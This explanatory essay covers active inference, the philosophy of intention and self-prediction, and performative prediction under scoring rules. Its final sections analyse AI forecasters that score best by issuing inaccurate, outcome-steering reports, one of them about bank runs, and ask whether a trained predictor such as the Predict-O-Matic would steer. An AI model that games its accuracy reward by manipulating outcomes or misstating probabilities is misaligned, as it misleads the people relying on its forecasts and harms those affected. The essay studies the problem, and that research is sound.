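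The difference between the forecast and the target affects the calculations as well as the labels. Bayes' rule relates probabilities within one distribution, so combining a term from the forecast with one from the target can give wrong answers. Many versions of the theory also require the two distributions to share the same link between hidden states and observations, so each constrains the other.

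For example, the courier has a 30% chance of arriving on time on congested days and a 90% chance on clear days, so any target she sets for the traffic implies a target for arriving on time between 30% and 90%. She can't consistently have a target of 99%, however much she wants to be punctual. Champion and colleagues show more generally that when observations reveal the hidden state imperfectly, only some preferences over observations are compatible with the agent's model.

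It is also unclear whether a target represents how often an outcome should happen or how good it is. A commenter on Alexander's post asked why someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 would want a mixture of 75% apples and 25% oranges, when apples are better.

The formula for expected free energy can favour the mixture. Suppose the target is 75% apples and 25% oranges, and the hidden state is which fruit the agent will get. Certain apples have an expected free energy of 0.29. A lottery that gives apples 75% of the time scores worse on the goal-seeking part, at 0.56, but seeing which fruit arrives provides 0.56 of information gain. Subtracting this gain leaves a total of zero, so the agent prefers the lottery to certain apples, even though it likes apples better. The gain comes from resolving uncertainty that the agent created by choosing the lottery. With the goal-seeking part alone,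 it would choose certain apples.

### Deep Blue

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the idea that prediction and planning are the same thing. His counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue calculated where its possible moves would lead and separately scored the resulting positions. It played very well without ever predicting that it would win.

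Yudkowsky accepts that the human brain sometimes reuses predictive machinery to control movement, but considers this an accident of evolution. Human metabolism similarly uses superoxide, a dangerously reactive by-product, as a chemical signal, but that doesn't mean all signalling must work that way.

One reply is that active inference describes behaviour and need not name a mechanism. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, the theory treats living systems "as if" they planned by minimising expected free energy. Eli Sennesh, a researcher who commented on Alexander's post, compares the theory to a language in which people can write many different models. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about perception, arguing that a brain that gets close to the correct Bayesian beliefs has thereby minimised free energy, whatever method it used.

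In this descriptive sense, active inference covers Deep Blue too. We can give each final position a target probability that rises with its score. Both players see the whole board, so if we assume the opponent always makes the best reply, the information gain is zero. Minimising expected free energy then picks the same moves as maximising the score.

The reply answers the counterexample, but it weakens the case that human brains combine prediction and planning. If the description also fits a machine that kept the two apart, then its fit to people is no evidence that their brains combine them. Showing that would take evidence about how the brain produces actions. Deep Blue proves that planning doesn't have to work by predicting one's own success, but it isn't evidence of how people plan.

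Yudkowsky also objects to adding the two parts. In a comment, he compares the equations to a town sign that lists the elevation, the population and the year of founding, and then their total. Sennesh would answer that the two parts of free energy share a unit, since both measure information. That is true, and it makes the sum legitimate, but it doesn't settle how much the courier should give up in order to learn. In her example, the back lanes score 0.22 worse on the goal-seeking part only because her preference for being on time was 0.9. With a preference of 0.99, they would have scored 0.46 worse, and the information gained would still have been 0.69.

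A commenter who partly disagrees with Yudkowsky raises a different problem, which appears when there are too many possible actions to examine one by one. Someone planning a blog post has to decide whether to write it for Alice or for Bob. To decide, she needs to predict whether the post will include a certain idea, but that is also her choice, and it depends partly on whom she is writing for. She has to switch between predicting her own choices and making them, and the commenter suspects that other intelligent systems would have to do the same. Even if she predicts that she will probably include the idea, she hasn't yet decided to and can still leave it out.

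## Is an intention a prediction that makes itself true?

An intention often works like a prediction that makes itself true, but the two are not quite the same, because people also intend things they don't expect to manage. The case for treating them as the same starts with the British philosopher Paul Grice's observation in 1971 that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". Kieran Setiya explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention (2022) that the oddness makes sense if intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, since the speaker would then be taking back part of what she had just said.

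Philosophers call this view cognitivism, and they disagree about how closely intention and belief are connected. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, names David Velleman and Setiya as philosophers who identify an intention with a belief about what one will do. Other cognitivists, including Grice, make the weaker claim that nobody can intend to do something without believing they will do it.

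A person can believe she will do something without intending to do it. Lennertz imagines someone who always sleepwalks to the store when she naps. As she lies down, she can sincerely say "I will go to the store today" without intending to go.

### Velleman's self-fulfilling expectations

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself true and that a person holds because she wants it to come true. The expectation must also represent itself as being of this kind. The sleepwalker's expectation isn't an intention, because she would walk to the store whether or not she expected to.

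The definition includes the desire because some self-fulfilling expectations are unwelcome. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, gives the example of an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep. The belief keeps him awake, and he knows it does, but we wouldn't say he intends to stay awake. If he held the belief because he wanted to stay awake, it would look much more like an intention.

Velleman also has to explain how an expectation leads anyone to act, since expecting rain does not make it rain. His early answer was that people want to know what they are doing. If the courier expects to take the motorway but takes the other road, she no longer understands her own behaviour. She can avoid this by taking the motorway. Velleman later replaced the desire for self-knowledge with an aim that operates below the level of the person's own desires.

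Michael Bratman objects that this motive would apply to too many expectations. The courier may expect to trip over a customer's step or mispronounce his name. Velleman need not call these expectations intentions, because the courier doesn't want them to come true. But if she is generally motivated to do what she expects to do, she should feel some pull towards tripping, which she doesn't.

The courier's evidence also poses a difficulty. Before she decides, her best evidence about her route is that she takes the motorway on 20% of mornings. If deciding to take the motorway means coming to believe that she will, then she believes it because she wants it to be true, and her evidence doesn't support it. Grice complained that this would make decision "licensed wishful thinking". He thought that we infer what we will do from what we have already willed and what we know of our abilities, so the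 willing itself can't be a belief.

Velleman replies that an agent may form a belief before having evidence for it, provided she knows that forming it will make it true. Suppose she will have either soup or salad for lunch, depending on which she believes she will have. Once she holds either belief, she has good evidence for it, because she knows that she holds it and that such beliefs make themselves true. A critic can answer that this evidence comes too late, because she needed a justification for forming the belief and had none when she formed it.

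### A leap of faith

Rae Langton's *Intention as Faith* (2004) compares this kind of belief to faith, starting from a story by the American philosopher William James. A climber in the Alps can escape only by a terrible leap, and has never made one like it. If he is confident, his confidence steadies him and he gets across. If he doubts himself, he hesitates until he is exhausted, then misses his foothold and falls. His belief that he will succeed is both wishful and self-fulfilling, as an intention is on Velleman's account.

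Holton divides Langton's worry into two parts, one of which is whether people can form self-fulfilling beliefs at all. Suppose a box contains a square of card that is whatever colour you believe it is. You know that any belief about the colour would be correct, but that gives you no reason to believe it is red rather than green. Velleman can say that in the lunch case, a desire for soup settles which belief you form. It is less clear that wanting a red card would enable you to believe the card is red.

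The other part is whether people ought to form such beliefs even if they can. A belief is supposed to fit the world, but the climber adopts his for its effect on the world. Setiya suggests that we are sometimes entitled to believe we will do something without prior evidence, perhaps when we know how to do it. This covers someone who knows how to make soup, but not the climber, who has no idea whether he can make the leap. Berislav Marušić is more permissive and holds that it is enough to know that carrying out the intention is up to you.

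Both answers defend ordinary decisions against the charge of wishful thinking. But they make intentions seem less like other beliefs, because they give intentions their own rule of evidence, one that can't be used to forecast the weather or traffic.

### Intending without believing

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He presses hard, but he can't tell whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, he is making ten copies intentionally, even though he doesn't believe he is.

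Cognitivists have several replies:

- **He intends only to try.** If the tenth sheet turns out blank, though, it seems wrong to say that he did everything he intended. The reply also has trouble with a forgetful person who intends to post some bills on the way to work, since he may not even believe that he will try.
- **He does know that he is making ten copies**, in the sense that he is engaged in making them and may have to go over the faint ones again. This works less well for intentions about tomorrow, when nothing is under way yet.
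- **Belief comes in degrees.** Forming an intention makes a person more confident that he will do the thing than he would otherwise have been, even if he isn't confident enough to believe it outright.

The last reply is the most plausible, but it weakens the view considerably. An intention to make ten copies could then accompany any forecast of success, as long as the intention raised that forecast.

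Lennertz finds the same difficulty in everyday speech. On a busy Friday, someone whose roommate has run out of eggs says "I will probably go to the store today". She already seems to have some kind of intention, because it would now be a mistake to lend her car to a friend for the whole day if she needs it for the trip. Lennertz argues that she either intends to go without believing she will, or has a partial intention that doesn't commit her to going. Cognitivists would prefer the second description, but it means giving up the idea that every intention is a commitment.

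### Intentions as commitments

Bratman's own theory makes commitment central and leaves belief out. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he describes an intention as an attitude that controls what a person does, resists reconsideration and prompts further reasoning about means. Once the courier has decided on the motorway, she stops comparing routes and starts looking for change for the toll. Such commitments let people decide in advance, when they have time to think, and coordinate with others and with their own later selves. The carbon copier fits this theory because he can be committed to making ten copies while doubting that he will succeed.

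Cognitivists think they can explain better than Bratman why intentions should be consistent. It is irrational to intend to be in two towns at noon, and if intentions involve beliefs, this is because the person would have to believe something impossible. Bratman's original explanation was that consistent plans usually get us more of what we want, which makes consistency a good policy but doesn't show why breaking it is irrational every time. Holton adds that it is not obvious how intentions could help people coordinate if people didn't generally believe they would do what they intend. A customer stays at home to meet the courier because he expects her to come.

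Bratman has a similar objection to the cognitivists. Suppose the courier intends to take the motorway and believes that she will need change for the toll. If rationality required only consistent beliefs, she could satisfy it by predicting that she will happen to have some change. But she ought to intend to bring some. A commitment creates pressure to act, which is hard to derive from rules for forecasting.

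### Forecasting a choice while making it

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that someone choosing between options should have no probabilities for which one she will choose. Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Their view conflicts with the idea that deciding is a kind of believing, which implies that the courier settles a forecast about herself each time she chooses a route.

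White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* illustrates the idea with someone who is wondering whether to get up and judges that she will probably stay in bed. This forecast doesn't help her decide. If she takes it as a reason to get up, and it persuades her, the forecast is no longer true and the reason disappears. If she takes it as a reason to stay in bed, she overlooks that she can make the forecast false by getting up.

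Levi and Spohn also have an argument from betting. A common way to measure a person's probabilities is to ask what bets she would accept. If she would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 70%. Now consider the courier who plans in the ordinary way, for whom the road is worth 5 and the motorway 4. Someone offers her one of two bets on her own choice:

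- A bet that costs 10 and pays 12 if she takes the motorway. By accepting and taking the motorway, she ends up with 4 + 2 = 6, which beats 5. She accepts.
- A bet that costs 0.1 and pays 1 if she takes the motorway. By accepting and taking the motorway, she ends up with 4 + 0.9 = 4.9. She declines and takes the road.

If these bets measured her probabilities, the first would show that she thinks her probability of taking the motorway is at least 83%, and the second that she thinks it is below 10%. According to Spohn, her willingness to bet on her own act depends on how much she stands to gain, not on the odds. He concludes that probabilities of one's own acts make no sense.

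In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) considers bets on the option the agent prefers. Suppose the courier prefers the road to the motorway. A bet that pays 1 if she takes the road is worth buying at any price below 1, because she can buy it and then take the road. If her probability equals the highest price she should pay, she must be certain that she will take the road. But Levi holds that she has an option only if she regards it as a serious possibility. The motorway would then no longer be an option, and she would have nothing left to decide.

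Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, thinks that being willing to buy the bet *and* take the road doesn't show that she would buy the bet on its own. At a price of 0.99, she gains 0.01 if she takes the road and loses 0.99 if she doesn't, so the slightest doubt that she will take it should put her off. Levi replies that the case leaves no room for doubt, because she can simply choose to buy the bet and take the road.

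*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, by Hájek, gives a more basic reply: bets don't measure probabilities when the bet affects the event. Hájek is highly confident of falling asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it, because he would lie awake worrying about the money. The courier's bets also affect the event. The first one makes the motorway her best option, so her accepting it isn't evidence of how likely she was to take the motorway before the offer. This reply seems right, and Levi's and Spohn's betting arguments don't work without the link between probabilities and betting rates.

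Hájek also draws on the philosopher James Joyce, who argues that a person making a choice has better evidence about it than anyone watching, because her own will is part of that evidence. Someone ordering a drink, for example, may notice a slight inclination towards red wine before anyone else could detect it. While still reading the menu, she can also judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and far more likely to order either than a shot of petrol.

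Despite his slogan, Levi accepts that someone can have probabilities for her own options without contradicting herself, but he says they are useless for choosing. Hájek's best counterexample is a model of deliberation by Brian Skyrms. The agent starts with a probability for each option, works out the options' expected values, raises the probability of any option that beats her current average, and repeats. If the courier starts at 50% for each route, her average is 4.5, so she keeps raising the probability of taking the road until it is almost 100%.

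The probabilities add nothing in the courier's case, since she could have just compared 5 with 4. They matter when an option's value depends on how likely the agent is to choose it. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal theorist who thinks she will probably take one box should also think that the opaque box is probably full. Levi instead concludes that Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually set it up, is not a proper decision problem. He objects that if the problem states only how often people take one box when the predictor expected them to, one has to assign probabilities to the agent's choices to work out how often the predictor is right when people take one box. Stating the second figure directly avoids this.

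Katia Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek has overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. Having a probability for one's choice is different from treating that probability as a reason. The person in bed can know that she usually stays there, and White's argument shows only that this shouldn't count for or against getting up. Huw Price has also moved towards this position. According to Hájek, Price now suggests that people may have such probabilities while deciding, but that they are "muted" and don't guide the decision. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, attribute some of the dispute to terminology.

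### Professor Procrastinate

White's argument about the person in bed covers only the choice she is making now. People also forecast their later choices, and these forecasts can matter a great deal. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the standard example in 1986. An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and nothing prevents him from accepting and writing the review. But he knows himself, and predicts that if he accepts, he will never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will write it.

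Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by the other person 6, and no review 0. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that he would write the review if he accepted, accepting is worth 1 and declining is worth 6, so he should decline. Jackson and Pargetter agree that he should decline, and philosophers call their position *actualism*. Their opponents, *possibilists*, say that he should accept, because accepting and writing is the best thing he can do and whether he does it is up to him.

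Velleman allows the professor to settle the matter by forming the belief that he will write the review, but only if he knows that the belief would make itself true. The professor's record suggests that it wouldn't.

White thinks both sides are partly right. He imagines a friend who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only predicting. The friend is treating his own choice as if it were someone else's. But a person who knows she always ends up saying something cruel to her mother on the phone may be right not to call on Mother's Day, even though she could call and be kind.

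White proposes an *anti-opportunism constraint* to separate these cases. People may plan around their own expected failings, but may not use those failings to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better or stronger-willed.

Changing the numbers shows what this would rule out. Suppose the editor offers weekly deadlines, which raise the professor's chance of finishing to 70%. Accepting is now worth 7 and declining 6, so he should accept. But he also values having his weekends free at 3, and he keeps them unless he writes the review. Counting the weekends, declining is worth 9 and accepting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9, so he declines.

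If the professor were certain to finish, accepting would be worth 10 and he would have to give up his weekends. He gets to keep them only because he is unreliable. Maximizing expected value allows this because it treats his future laziness as a fact about the world, like the traffic. White's constraint appears to forbid it. The professor could still decline for the editor's sake, as he did when his chance of finishing was 10%.

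### Predictions that work as controllers

Yudkowsky denies that prediction and planning are the same thing, but he describes a mental state much like the one in Velleman's definition. When he has trouble getting out of bed, he occasionally pictures himself getting up in a few moments, puts that picture in the part of his mind that holds his next movements, and lets it happen. The picture feels like a prediction, and past experience changes it to some extent. But he regards it as a plan because its actual role is "as a controller".

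Yudkowsky insists that this is not self-deception. He doesn't persuade himself that he is more likely to get up than past mornings would suggest, and he keeps the question of what is true separate from the question of which beliefs would be useful. For the same reason, he rejects "hyperstition", which means believing something in order to make it true. He grants that it can work, since people who expect their beliefs to come true may overwrite the same controlling picture without realising it.

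He also uses the method to help himself stay sane. He thinks AI is likely to destroy the world, and he avoids giving himself a script in which he falls apart over it. He says it would be wrong to describe this as deciding not to *expect* to go insane, because that would mean choosing a belief for its effects.

Velleman could also deny that this is self-deception, but he would say that the picture is a belief, and an honest one because it comes true. The two accounts differ when the method fails. Suppose someone who has got up promptly on three of the last ten mornings pictures herself getting up, and then stays in bed. If the picture was a belief, it was false, and her own record was evidence against it. If it was a plan, her forecast of 30% was reasonable and her mistake was in what she did, like that of the shopper who came home with margarine.

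Yudkowsky's classification handles this case better, and it also handles the carbon copier, who can plan for ten copies while forecasting eight. His only evidence is his own introspection, and he expects almost nobody to recognise what he describes. But the distinction doesn't depend on introspection, because it also applies to a thermostat, which isn't misreading the temperature when it is set to 20 degrees in a room at 15.

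Forecasts and plans are harder to keep apart when a plan has many parts, as the commenter with the blog-post example argued in reply to Yudkowsky. The commenter also describes a programming project that could be ambitious or modest. The ambitious version would need new foundations, which the programmer should build straight away, while the modest version needs only a few patches. She therefore has to predict which version she will end up making before she knows what to do first. But she will learn whether the ambitious version is feasible by doing the early work. Levi's restriction doesn't rule out this kind of forecast, as long as she isn't deciding on the ambitious version at the same moment.

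Switching back and forth can lead to a worse plan, because the forecast can determine the plan. Suppose a blog post is worth 10 if the writer aims it at Alice and includes a certain idea, 6 if she aims it at Bob and leaves the idea out, and 0 otherwise. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will include the idea, aiming at Alice is worth 3 and aiming at Bob is worth 4.2. She chooses Bob, and then leaves the idea out. If she had put the chance at 80%, she would have chosen Alice and included it. With only four combinations, she could compare them all and pick the best without forecasting her own choices. A real post has too many combinations to compare, so a writer who underestimates her chance of including the idea may choose the worse post and then find that her forecast was right.

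## What happens when a prediction changes the thing predicted?

When a prediction changes the thing predicted, there may be several accurate forecasts, just one, or none. Suppose a depot clerk posts the chance of delivery by noon on the tracking page, and customers act on it. They wait at home when the chance is high, so the courier rarely has to return, but they go out when it is low, and the repeat visits make the van late. The clerk therefore has to account for the effect of her forecast as well as the traffic.

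Write $f(p)$ for the probability that the parcel arrives by noon if she posts the forecast $p$. A forecast is a *fixed point* if it remains accurate after customers have reacted to it:

$$f(p) = p$$

Suppose the share of mornings on which parcels arrive on time depends on the posted forecast $p$ through the S-shaped curve $f(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$, which has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. (Real customers would react less strongly.) If the clerk posts 60%, parcels arrive on time on 65% of mornings. If she corrects her forecast to 65%, the on-time rate rises to 72%, and further corrections take it to 80%, 90% and 97%. If she starts by posting 40%, the rate is 35%, and the same honest corrections lower it to 28%, 20%, 10% and 3%.

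The fixed points at 0 and 1 are *attracting*, because a forecast near either one moves closer each time she corrects it. The one at 0.5 is *repelling*. A forecast of exactly 0.5 is just as accurate, but any small error grows with each correction. A fixed point is attracting if the slope of $f$ there is between −1 and 1. On this curve, the slope is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle.

### Does an accurate forecast always exist?

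Some forecasts turn out wrong because people act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of machine-learning research on forecasts that affect their own accuracy, gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses an older case in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, so there is no glut.

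Several writers in the early twentieth century concluded that accurate public forecasts of social events were impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with mathematical proofs that such forecasts can exist. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) explains that both proofs used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the curve $f$ can't start below 0 or end above 1, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the line $f(p) = p$ somewhere. The economist could therefore look for a forecast just gloomy enough that the farmers' reaction makes it true.

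If the curve does jump, there may be no such forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast over 70% leads to a risk of 20%, and any other forecast leads to 90%, so every forecast is wrong.

The unit could remove the jump by steadily increasing the share of patients who get the extra care, from none at a forecast of 60% to all of them at 80%. A forecast of 67% would then be accurate, but only a third of these patients would get the care, and two-thirds would die. The patients would do much better if the unit ignored the forecast and treated everyone.

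### Choosing what to believe

An agent's belief about itself can also have several fixed points. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines a man about to leap across a chasm. His chance of clearing it equals his confidence that he will. This is a more precise version of William James's climber. Here $f(p) = p$ for every $p$, so any degree of confidence is accurate, and he can't use evidence to choose one. He would rather be certain of success than of failure, but that seems to be a reason to want the belief rather than to think it true.

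Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that a person who must leap a chasm to save his life should believe whatever would be best if it were true, and that this isn't wishful thinking. Antill rejects *pragmatic* reasons for belief, which make having the belief useful, and defends *optimistic* ones, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. An offer of money for being confident would give the leaper a pragmatic reason to believe he will clear the chasm. He has an optimistic reason because clearing it would save his life.

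People usually form beliefs by finding out what is already the case. When the outcome depends on the belief, there is nothing yet to find out. According to Antill, the believer can then decide what will be true, and decisions should rest on what would be good. Because the belief makes itself true, forming it this way is also reliable. Antill concludes that someone who fails to believe the best option has made a mistake about what to believe, as well as a practical mistake.

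A critic can reply that a leaper who always believed the worst would be equally reliable, so the only reason to prefer the good belief to the bad one is that it is good. Antill can accept this, since deciding what will happen is supposed to differ from discovering it. But it means that optimistic reasons support a belief differently from evidence, as Velleman's critics said about intentions.

Antill's rule covers only beliefs that guarantee their own truth, so it doesn't apply to a tennis player whose confidence improves her game but doesn't ensure that she wins. Suppose a second leaper has a 20% chance of success with no confidence and a 70% chance with complete confidence, and his chance rises steadily in between. If he is certain he will succeed, he is wrong three times in ten. His belief is accurate only if he puts his chance at 40%, because that level of confidence gives him a 40% chance.

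### Fixed-point decision theory

Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, sketches a decision theory that covers both leapers. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory", and several researchers contributed to the idea. An agent in this theory doesn't start with probabilities. It starts with a map, $b$, from any probabilities it might adopt to the probabilities that would then be correct. It settles on actual probabilities by applying two rules:

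- **Epistemic constraint:** the probabilities must be a fixed point of the map, so $b(p) = p$.
- **Instrumental constraint:** among the fixed points, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected value.

For an ordinary belief, the map gives the same chance whatever the agent's confidence. If the chance of rain is 30% regardless of her opinion, then 30% is the only fixed point, so she can't choose any other confidence. Greaves's leaper can choose any confidence, so he chooses 100%, while the second leaper has to choose 40%.

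The second leaper has a 40% chance of surviving with an accurate belief, and would have a 70% chance with a false certainty. FixDT's epistemic constraint rules out the false belief even though it would make him more likely to survive. Someone who cared only about surviving would still want the false belief.

Demski then asks whether choosing beliefs could replace choosing actions. A robot might have a motor that starts when the robot is confident that it will start, and otherwise stays off. "The motor will start" and "the motor will stay off" are both self-fulfilling, so the robot acts by adopting the better prediction. It doesn't need a list of available actions, because anything in the world that responds to its beliefs counts as an action. Demski compares typing, where the fingers respond to what the typist expects them to type, with a general stationing troops. The idea resembles Velleman's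 view of intention, and also active inference, except that in FixDT the agent may not bias its beliefs towards success.

### Can the agent learn what it controls?

A theory without a list of actions is much less useful if a programmer has to tell the robot which beliefs move which motors. The robot should be able to discover this for itself, but Demski doubts that it can. It could draw the curve if it could try different probabilities and see the true probability each one produced, but it sees only whether the motor started, and only for the probabilities it adopted.

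Suppose the robot wants the motor to start, and the motor really follows the clerk's S-shaped curve. The robot also considers a rival hypothesis, that the true chance of starting is always half the chance the robot believes. It averages the two hypotheses, weighting each by how much it trusts it. If the rival has more than a fifth of the weight, the average has only one fixed point, at 0. The robot therefore has to believe that the motor will stay off, and the motor does stay off. Both hypotheses predicted this perfectly, so neither loses any weight, and the robot never learns that it could have started the motor.

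The robot can learn more near an attracting fixed point. If it believes the motor has a 90% chance of starting, the motor starts 97% of the time, so hypotheses that raise the belief gain credit. Near a repelling fixed point, hypotheses that move the belief towards that point lose credit. The robot may therefore be able to learn the attracting points if it gets close enough to one.

A reviewer of Demski's post sees nothing wrong with settling for attracting fixed points, and sketches how the learning could work. An agent faces two switches and doesn't know which is which. One does whatever the agent believes it will do, and the other behaves like a fair coin. If the first switch has usually done what the agent expected and the second has landed each way about equally often, the agent can work out that it controls the first. Demski worries that which fixed points attract depends on how the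 world reacts, so terrible ones can attract while wonderful ones repel.

Demski illustrates this with a television network that forecasts how many banks will suffer runs. The network reports honestly, and when several forecasts would be accurate, it picks the one with the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. If it forecasts 100, there are 105. When it honestly corrects the forecast to 105, there are about 110, and each further correction raises the number again.

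The executives then borrow an idea from active inference and bias the forecast towards the outcome they want by cutting 10% from every honest figure. The number of runs now falls. After the week with 105 runs, they report 94.5, and about 99 happen. The next week they report 89, and about 94 happen.

This works only while viewers take the reported number at face value. If they learn about the cut and undo it, they react to 105 as before, and the runs keep increasing. The reported figures are also no longer probabilities or estimates in the usual sense, because nobody is trying to make them match what happens. Demski therefore thinks the method will work in some cases and fail in many of the interesting ones.

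The robot could avoid biased beliefs if its motor corrected for them. The motor might take the robot's probabilities, shift them towards better outcomes and act on the result, so that only good actions were fixed points. But it would need information about which outcomes are better and how to reach them. Demski observes that such a motor might as well choose the best action directly, which is ordinary planning.

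### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

Unlike the television network, which cares about bank runs, a forecaster paid only for accuracy has no reason to prefer fewer of them. It can still have a reason to prefer some outcomes over others.

A *scoring rule* pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what happened. For an event that either happens or doesn't, one version of the quadratic score is

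$$\text{score} = 2 \times (\text{probability given to what happened}) - \big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big]$$

If the true probability doesn't depend on the forecast, the forecaster earns most on average by reporting it. Misstating it by $e$ lowers that average by $2e^2$. Scoring rules under which the honest report is the only best one are called *strictly proper*. Their usual justification assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

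An accurate forecast of $p$ scores $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ on average, which is 0.905 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. A forecaster who can't affect the event can't exploit this difference. But if both 0.95 and 0.5 are fixed points, the forecaster scores higher by announcing 0.95 and so making it true, which means that rewarding accuracy also rewards making events easier to predict.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide from the forecast whether to withdraw their money, and the accurate forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Their formula for the readers' reaction lets us work out the quadratic score for other reports too:

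| Reported chance of a run | Actual chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecast that scores highest is that a bank run is certain. It is inaccurate, and making it nearly guarantees a run. Among the accurate forecasts, 10% and 90% score the same, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to choose the one that makes a run less likely.

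### How large the errors can be

The forecaster exaggerates because the penalty for a small misstatement is very small. Starting from a fixed point, the penalty for an error of 1 percentage point is one hundredth of the penalty for an error of 10 points, while the benefit of pushing the world towards certainty is still a tenth as large. The benefit therefore exceeds the penalty when the error is small enough, except in special cases, such as when the forecast has no influence at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when the world's reaction is smooth and drawn at random in a suitable way, a best-scoring report strictly between the extremes is almost never accurate.

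Even a modest influence on the outcome can make an inaccurate forecast score best. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 points raises the true probability by 2 points, and the only accurate forecast is 80%. Under the quadratic score, a report of 90% has the best expected score, but the true probability is then 82%. In general, when the effect is steady, the error can be up to half the change in true probability that moving the forecast from 0% to 100% would cause. If each 10-point rise in the forecast raises the true probability by 5 points, that change is 50 points, and the report can be wrong by as much as 25.

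Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with 948 randomly chosen reactions. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, about what results from overstating one outcome and understating another by 7 percentage points each. The examples are artificial and the reactions simple, so they do not show how large a real forecaster's errors would be.

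A report can also be nearly accurate yet far from the only exactly accurate forecast. In an example from a proof by Oesterheld and colleagues, the true probability is always close to the forecast, but the two are equal only at 80%. Under the quadratic score, the best report is 0%. The event then has a 2.4% chance of happening, so the report is nearly right and earns 0.95 on average, compared with 0.68 for the honest 80%. If the event is a charity reaching its fundraising target, the forecaster's better score leaves the charity with a 2.4% chance of success instead of 80%.

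A forecaster who makes several forecasts can raise her total score by stating something she knows is false. In another of Greaves's cases, a woman can see a child in front of her. Ten more children are indoors, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten come out. Under the quadratic score, she gets 1 for the first child and 0.5 for each of the others if she is honest, or 6 in total. If she denies that the first child is there, she gets −1 for that child and 1 for each of the others, or 9 in total.

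A different scoring rule can sometimes help. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rules keep the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's influence has a known limit. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. Even where the rules work, the forecaster prefers one of the most extreme fixed points. The rules also make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, which would be impractical for paying people or training a machine. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but the model also includes audits.

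### Would a trained predictor steer?

These results describe a forecaster that searches for the report with the best score. A machine that has learned to predict from data might not search this way. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company with a powerful prediction machine. An intern points out that when any of several predictions would come true if the machine gave it, the machine's choice determines which future happens. Choosing at random would make the machine impartial, but companies and nations would then rise or fall by chance.

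John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, replies that the machine probably wouldn't steer. Its model of the world might include an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat this as one more object, the way a neuroscientist studies brains. It would need special code, an "ego", to recognise the object as itself and exploit the connection. John_Maxwell also argues that the machine has no access to its prediction while it is still working it out.

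In the comments, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. A machine that predicts its own behaviour would need to represent its methods twice, once to make predictions and once in its picture of the world. He argued that using the same machinery for both would be simpler and would give the machine the "ego". John_Maxwell answered that being good at predicting something doesn't require recognising it as oneself. Neither had an experiment to settle this.

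Lukas Finnveden makes a more useful distinction, based on how the machine is trained. If its predictions affect the data it is tested on during training, training will favour versions that find fixed points, regardless of how those versions represent themselves. A machine trained only on past data, with no further training afterwards, probably won't learn to find them. John_Maxwell's reply works best for this second case.

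A system can reach a fixed point without choosing the most predictable one. *Predictors as Agents* argued that a predictor would settle on whichever fixed point gave it the best score, but its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a system gives prediction A 70% of the time and prediction B 30% of the time, and each comes true when given. Its training data will then contain A and B in those proportions, and training will make it copy them even if B is easier to predict. Training may favour fixed points that are simpler to learn, but the system doesn't compare the possible futures and pick the one with the best score.

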